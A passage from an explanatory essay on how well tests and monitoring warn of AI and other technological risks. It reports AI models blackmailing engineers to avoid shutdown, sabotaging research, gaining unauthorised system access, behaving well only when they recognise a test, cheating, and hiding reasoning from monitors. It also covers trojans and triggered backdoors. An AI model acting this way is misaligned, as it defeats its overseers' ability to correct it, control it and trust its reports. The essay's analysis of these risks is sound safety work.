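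In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models failed almost completely and larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if only larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on weaker models would give no warning.

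Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right independently with probability p, and gets credit only when every step is right, it passes a ten-step task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
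|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A seemingly modest improvement from 90% to 99% per step takes a hundred-step task from practically impossible to more than one success in three. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores rose smoothly. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by using harsh scoring.

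Their reply does not rule out sudden harm. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so only the all-or-nothing score matters to the victim. But the reply does offer accuracy per step as a better indicator. Someone who knows the steps can track it and see the danger growing while success on the whole task is still close to zero.

### Forecasting how long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which also tends to change smoothly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They defined a model's horizon as the time experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In the simple calculation above, a model with an error rate of e per step has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, so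 halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth then sped up to a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Narayanan about warning signs and now works at METR, forecast the trend. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already looked much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. In November,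 METR found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but the January forecast looks more accurate than the March one.

The smooth trend also covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies can easily train models in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically. A steady trend there is weak evidence that other abilities will improve as predictably.

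### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous model's estimate was five hours, so the interval is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold increase. METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

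Harder tests are expensive because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

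These problems affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human task completion times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for them as thirty-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, there is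 no single answer to whether progress is gradual, but people can still ask whether they had warning of a particular dangerous ability.

Measurement is even harder when success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed evaluations for METR. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

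The errors may run in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Access to a company's private evidence does not always provide a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

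All this weakens Christiano's case for learning from earlier models. That case is strongest when a safety method has passed tests at several levels of ability, but testers who can't tell a small increase from a thirteenfold one don't know how many levels they have covered.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

Faults can appear in areas that nobody thought to test. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took finished language models and trained them further (fine-tuning) on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave harmful advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over humans. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

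The broad misconduct did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. In another version of the experiment, the models misbehaved only if the prompt contained a particular trigger.

Ordinary questions easily exposed the fault in models without the trigger, but a company that tested only the models' code would have missed most of it. Models with the trigger gave clean answers to ordinary questions about as often as sound models did, so those answers were almost no evidence that a model was free of the fault.

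### Watching traits inside a model

A measurement inside the model might reveal a fault like this before it affects behaviour. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they instructed a model to display it and then to do the opposite. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, under each set of instructions. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for that trait.

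They then fine-tuned the models, saving a checkpoint every ten training steps. They ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the activations had moved along the seven directions. A statistical model converted this movement into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers in a separate behavioural test were misaligned.

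Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four sets of training data and tested it on three others, including risky financial advice. The test covered 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Training loss, the usual measure of training progress, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

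The monitor rarely gave advance warning, however. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the behavioural threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been early warnings scored as errors.

The monitor therefore mainly does the job of the behavioural test with fewer resources. A bank supervisor who measures leverage can find weakness years before any loss, but these researchers mostly detected misconduct as it began.

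How much a silent monitor should reassure anyone depends on where they use it:

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | How far silence favours "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The same four models and training method | 1.8% | About 53 to 1 |
| The same models, but training changes all their weights | About 22% | About 4.5 to 1 |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, after recalibration | 16% | At most 6 to 1 |
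| The same Qwen model, without recalibration | 100% | Not at all |

A simpler statistical method did better on the larger Qwen model without recalibration, missing 34.5%. Recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor for models that were already misaligned when training began.

The fault also developed at different speeds. In the main experiments, which trained only a small set of added weights, the activations drifted over about 60 steps. When the researchers trained all the weights, most of the drift happened within the first ten steps, before the first checkpoint after training began. Whether the fault appears gradual therefore depends partly on the training method and on how often someone checks the activations.

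The false-alarm rate would matter more in ordinary training. Almost half the checkpoints in the test were dangerous. If only 1% were, about a third of the alarms would be correct at the same low error rates. The alarms would still be useful, because an alarm only has to prompt a behavioural test. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise evaluations.

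### A treacherous turn that did not appear

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, funded a programme called TrojAI to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an AI model shows only when it receives a particular trigger. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an attempt to produce something more like Bostrom's treacherous turn.

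The evaluation team trained agents in simple simulated environments using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. A signal or a second agent represented the human observer. The rewards favoured a treacherous turn, but none of the agents learned one. The team could easily instil this behaviour deliberately, by tampering with the training data or by training an agent to imitate examples.

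Goertzel had suggested experiments like this on weak AIs. The null result counts slightly against the idea that concealment arises easily, but simple agents may have been unable to learn it whatever the rewards. If the experiment had only a 10% chance of producing a treacherous turn in a world where capable systems conceal their aims, the likelihood ratio against that world is 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

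The planted behaviours show more clearly what tests can miss. In one environment, an agent crossed a grid to a goal while avoiding squares of lava. The team trained it to walk into the lava if it saw five lava squares arranged in a cross. Random layouts rarely contained that cross. If one layout in 10,000 did, the agent would have a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural trojans", triggers that nobody planted, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too. Statistical checks on a model's weights worked best on small models. Working backwards to find the trigger did better as models grew, but today's large language models have too many possible inputs for a full search.

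Tests for ordinary faults have similar gaps. Researchers at Anthropic point out that fixed sets of prompts miss rare failures because they cover far fewer queries than real use. If a test finds no failures in 10,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. A service that handles 10 million queries a day could still produce up to 3,000 failures a day, even if users asked the same kinds of questions as the testers.

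Users may also ask questions that testers did not think of. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, a co-author of *Emergent Misalignment*, describes researchers asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A tester who asked only once would have seen a reasonable-looking forecast.

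### When a model recognises the test

Sampling more prompts does not help much if the model can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on one evaluation of misaligned behaviour. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review posted on LessWrong, reports that the score rose to 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. The original score therefore clearly depended, at least partly, on that awareness. The intervention might have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% is not necessarily its rate of misconduct in real use.

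The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 8% of test scenarios that it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. A safe model never misbehaves. The evidence from 100 clean scenarios is then:

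| Share of scenarios the model recognises | Chance that the unsafe model passes all 100 | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% | About 4,200 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 90% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

If the model recognises 90% of scenarios, 1,000 clean results would raise the ratio to about 3,000. So testers can make up for the model recognising most scenarios by running more tests, but only if it recognises each scenario independently. If all the scenarios have the same telltale style, it may recognise all of them or none.

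Testers have also looked for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped staff conclude the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating, which suggests the model was not hiding everything.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites findings from two companies. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a company's description of a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Clean written reasoning from these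 models should therefore reassure an observer less than clean reasoning from models did in 2025. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is now working on methods that inspect internal activations instead.

### How far good training carries over

A model may also pass a test because its developers trained it on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

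Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked just as well with about 1/28 as much data. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on close copies of the test had not reduced misconduct on measures outside it. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was specifically about blackmail.

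Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test is risky because it hides a fault without removing it. Suppose half of models with a broad fault would normally fail the blackmail test, and safe models always pass. A safe model is then twice as likely to pass as a faulty one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2. If developers train every model on similar cases until only 5% of the faulty ones fail, the ratio drops to 1.05. A pass on a test that developers kept out of training would still have a ratio of 2.

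Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, lists two kinds of AI that would pass such tests without being safe. One knows it is being tested and behaves well in order to be released, and the other has merely learned the test cases as exceptions.

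The benefits of training sometimes extend beyond the cases used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes did better than the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. Passing a held-out test after such training is much better evidence that a fix works than passing the original test. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults.

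*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment training can still generalise to different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Tests that closely resemble the shared training might not tell the models apart.

In December 2026, Lindsey judged that alignment training overall "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging results from Kutasov and colleagues, who found large differences between kinds of training. But Lindsey's judgement does imply that good behaviour in one setting is usually weak evidence about behaviour in a very different one.

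### Warnings that tests did give

Bad test results are often more informative than good ones. Suppose 30% of unsafe models fail a test and 1% of safe models do. An unsafe model is then 30 times as likely to fail as a safe one, but a safe model is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.99/0.70).

Anthropic had warnings before several incidents in 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards.

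## Growing reliance on AI and failures that cannot be undone

Early warnings did not prevent Anthropic's incidents in 2026. A warning is useful only if people keep watching the system and can step in when it goes wrong. A system's good record could weaken both, because people who trust it may give it more work, check it less and lose practice at doing the work themselves.

AI's closest counterpart to leverage would be the amount of work an organisation hands over to AI divided by the amount its staff could check or take back. If AI agents make 1,000 changes a day to a company's software and the staff can properly review 100, the ratio is 10. The ratio rises when the agents do more. It also rises when the staff get worse at reviewing, which the company is less likely to notice.

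### How closely people check AI

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it usually works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two early experiments. Doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when AI marked suspicious spots, and doctors looking for breast cancer on X-rays did worse when they expected help from AI.

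Programmers who use AI agents have a similar problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time.

However, experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by Claude) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but now do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Some users may have got round to changing a setting they never liked, and people who distrusted the tool may have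 stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so growing trust may be part of the reason. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when many new users joined.

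Anthropic also studied about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic acknowledges that such averages can hide the riskiest uses.

People can approve an action without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude's requests. A careful reviewer would do the same if only the other 3% were bad, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did some programming, and one request in each session was a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early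 in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at three times the 13.6% rate and still miss most of them.

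How much harm inattention does depends on how many errors people were catching before. Suppose a new model makes 500 dangerous errors in a million actions, compared with 1,000 for the old one, and people respond by checking less carefully:

| Share of errors people catch | Errors that got through before | Errors that get through now |
|---|---|---|
| 17%, falling to 5% | 830 | 475 |
| 90%, falling to 80% | 100 | 100 |
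| 90%, falling to 50% | 100 | 250 |

The better model is a clear improvement if people were catching few errors before, but if they were catching most of them, a modest loss of attention cancels the whole gain. The gain can also disappear if people give the agents more work, just as building behind a levee cancels its protection. In the first row, the number of errors that get through returns to 830 once the agents have 1.75 times as much work.

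### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by how often they find at least one adenoma, because doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

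On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would conclude that AI raised detection by about three points, and would miss that both figures were below the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason.

But detection was also low on AI days. In a review of 20 earlier trials, AI raised detection by about eight points on average, so if the Polish doctors had only become worse at working alone, AI should have made up for much of the decline. Something else may have lowered detection on all days.

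Workload is one possible explanation. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They might only have changed their habits.

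Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much the doctors found. The patients also differed between the two periods, and although the drop in detection persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would happen if those centres had had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after.

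Studies elsewhere have not found a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
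|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After accounting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. They suggest both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. In that case, any loss of skill might be temporary.

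A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline over three years. But doctors also learn with practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

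van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable reading of the Polish result. They argue that doctors may stop practising a task that AI does reliably and pay more attention to others, such as deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to suggest a hypothesis, not settle it, but noted that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

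Evidence that AI makes doctors less skilled is therefore still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. If the effect is real, ordinary results would not reveal it, because a hospital that always uses AI finds out how well its doctors work without it only when the system fails. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, which would give hospitals an indicator of vulnerability, like leverage for a bank.

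### Waymo and what an average hides

Waymo reports, from its own analysis, an 82% reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on average, but much weaker evidence of how safe they are in any situation that makes up only a small share of the miles driven.

Suppose Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, spread evenly over the miles. Suppose also that 5% of those miles were on freeways, where Waymo was no safer than people. Waymo would then have had 5 crashes on freeways and 13 elsewhere. The headline figure would still be 82% fewer crashes, even though the cars were no safer than human drivers on freeways.

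California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no cars collided on Highway 101, so those incidents would not have affected its injury-crash figures.

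The three cars also made the same mistake in the same place, which suggests a shared fault. If three cars approach a closure and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it, all three will do so once in a million times. If they share a fault that makes them misread 1% of closures, all three will drive in once in a hundred times. Human drivers can misread the same signs too, but they differ from one another far more than cars running the same software do. Waymo's 270 million miles therefore provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, for the same reason that Christiano's automated systems could all fail together.

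Shared software also makes faults easier to deal with. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that after California banned Waymo from its freeways, the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order applied only to California. Safety problems had already led Waymo to halt freeway rides in the state once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

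In this case, outcome monitoring worked, partly because people paid attention to individual incidents as well as the crash rate. They noticed a fault before it had injured anyone, by the company's account, and both the regulator and the company acted. Stopping was also easy because Waymo could still use city streets and passengers could get a lift from a human driver. The same order would be much harder to give in a city where few people still knew how to drive and the bus company had closed.

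### When it pays to wait

Economists have a method for valuing the ability to reverse a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people will later learn more about the consequences. Waiting lets people use what they learn to decide whether to build, a choice they lose if they build now.

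The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system would yield 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case it also causes 80 of damage each year. Everyone will know after the first year whether it is safe, even if nobody deploys it, because researchers will have finished studying it. The expected values are:

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
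| Deploy now and withdraw it if unsafe | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Deploy now with no way to withdraw it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait a year and deploy only if safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In the first year, deployment has an expected value of 2, which is the gain of 10 minus an expected loss of 8 (a 10% chance of losing 80). In the second year, a developer who can still choose will run the system only if it is safe, so the expected value is 90% of 10, or 9. Deploying now is therefore best if the developer can withdraw the system, and waiting is better if not.

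Waiting a year is worth 9 because more information will arrive before the decision. Someone who overlooked that information would value waiting at only 2, the value of deploying blindly in the second year, and would deploy now because irreversible deployment is worth 4. Economists call the difference of 7 between the two values of waiting the quasi-option value. The OECD notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

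Irreversibility is not always a reason to wait, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it was. If the system yielded more than 15 in its first year, perhaps because it would help in an emergency, deploying it at once would be better even if the decision could not be undone.

In practice, an attempt to withdraw an unsafe system may fail. If it succeeds with probability w, deploying now is worth 4 + 7w, which is better than waiting only if w is above 5/7, or about 71%. Growing reliance could lower w without affecting the system's record. For example, a hospital's doctors may be able to manage easily without AI when the hospital starts using it, but not some years later. If the chance of successful withdrawal has fallen from 95% to 50% by the time the hospital adopts a new version, deploying that version at once is worth 7.5 instead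 of 10.65, and waiting becomes the better choice.

### When only deployment reveals the fault

In the example, researchers could find out whether the system was safe without deploying it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. For instance, people can study a forest's medicinal plants before anyone decides whether to clear it. In dependent learning, the information comes only from going ahead, as when a company must drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed.

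AI developers face both. They can study a model in the laboratory, but OpenAI's long-running model showed faults in limited use that earlier tests had missed. If only deployment can reveal a fault, waiting teaches nothing and loses most of its value. The developer then has these choices, assuming that nobody can withdraw the system from any place where it has been running:

| Choice | Expected value over two years |
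|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere now | 4 |
| Wait a year, then deploy everywhere | 2 |
| Try it in 5% of places, which reveals any fault | 8.75 |
| Try it in 5% of places, which reveals nothing, then deploy everywhere | 2.1 |
| Try it in 5% of places, which reveals any fault but lets the damage spread everywhere | −6.45 |

A small trial is by far the best choice if it reveals the fault and contains the damage, because it provides almost all the information at a twentieth of the risk. This is the strongest argument for Wildavsky's trial and error and for releasing AI in stages. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger when learning depends on development, but say that the right amount depends on how much development it takes to learn anything.

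Some dangerous faults would not show up in a small trial. Systems that fail only when many others fail would run normally in a trial covering 5% of places, and an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it would also pass. In both cases, the trial is worth at most 2.1, and a developer who believes its result learns nothing from it.

The last row describes a system whose damage spreads beyond where people deployed it, such as an AI that could copy itself to other computers. A trial of this system is worse than never using it, which has a value of 0.

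Caution can also keep a developer from using a useful system. If the damage from an unsafe system were 110 a year instead of 80, deploying without testing would lose 1 a year on average. A developer with no safe way to test the system would then never deploy it, even though it has a 90% chance of being safe and useful. Research that reveals faults without deployment therefore helps both people who want to deploy AI and people who fear it.

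### Harm that is slow and hard to reverse

Irreversible failures can be gradual. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future through incremental progress in AI, even without a sudden leap in ability or an AI that sets out to take power.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes may reinforce one another. A company that earns most of its money from AI can spend some of it on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and a government that raises most of its revenue from such companies has less need to please voters. By the time people want to reverse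 the process, they may no longer have enough influence to do so.

Most of the steps could look like improvements. Suppose a city hands the management of its water supply to AI and stops training new engineers, and 5% of the remaining engineers leave each year. After ten years, about 60% are left. If the city needs half of the original engineers to run the system by hand, it loses that ability in the fourteenth year. The water may be as clean and cheap as ever that year, so a monitor who watches only the results would not notice the loss.

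*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and questions the mechanisms behind both. It notes that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is a serious weakness if the early stages would cause mass unemployment, protests or new laws, because voters might slow the process while they still could.

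Another objection is that AI systems that reliably follow instructions could help people protect their interests. Someone could ask an AI adviser whether a new law would reduce voters' power and how to oppose it. This would help most if ordinary people had advisers as good as those of companies and governments, but less if companies had to automate to keep up with competitors even when everyone could see the danger.

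Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They call for research, international coordination and regulation to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. Their argument is about how institutions might respond to incentives, and it does not show that people are already losing control or how likely they are to lose it.

A slow loss of control could also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a series of small disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Over the many years before that event, people would have lost the ability to recover from it.

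The slow pace gives people time to act, but they need to measure the right thing. Average income could rise throughout the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The share of income that comes from work, or of tax revenue that comes from wages, would probably start to fall much earlier.

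## Safeguards that do not depend on calm readings

A better indicator helps only if someone acts on it while the headline figures still look good. A rule can make that more likely by requiring protection in advance, regardless of the recent record. Bank regulators have used such rules for decades, so there is some evidence of how they work and fail.

### The plain leverage ratio

Under Basel III, the bank rules that countries agreed on after the 2008 crisis, a bank's capital must be at least 3% of the sum of its total assets and certain other commitments. This caps its leverage at about 33 to 1. The requirement does not depend on measured risk, so a government bond counts as much as a risky loan of the same size.

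The 3% rule matters most when measured risk is low. At 4% volatility, the value-at-risk limit described earlier would allow a firm leverage of 10.7, so the 3% rule would make no difference. At 1% volatility, the value-at-risk limit would allow 43, but the 3% rule would hold the firm to 33.

The leverage ratio also has drawbacks. Because it requires the same capital for safe and risky assets, a bank at the limit can raise its profits by swapping Treasury bonds for riskier loans. The bank may also stop buying Treasuries in a panic, when the market most needs buyers. For this reason, the Federal Reserve temporarily left Treasuries out of the calculation in April 2020. In November 2025 American regulators permanently eased the ratio for the largest banks, which had faced a stricter version than the international minimum. Regulators generally use the leverage ratio alongside risk-weighted rules,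 which discourage risky assets.

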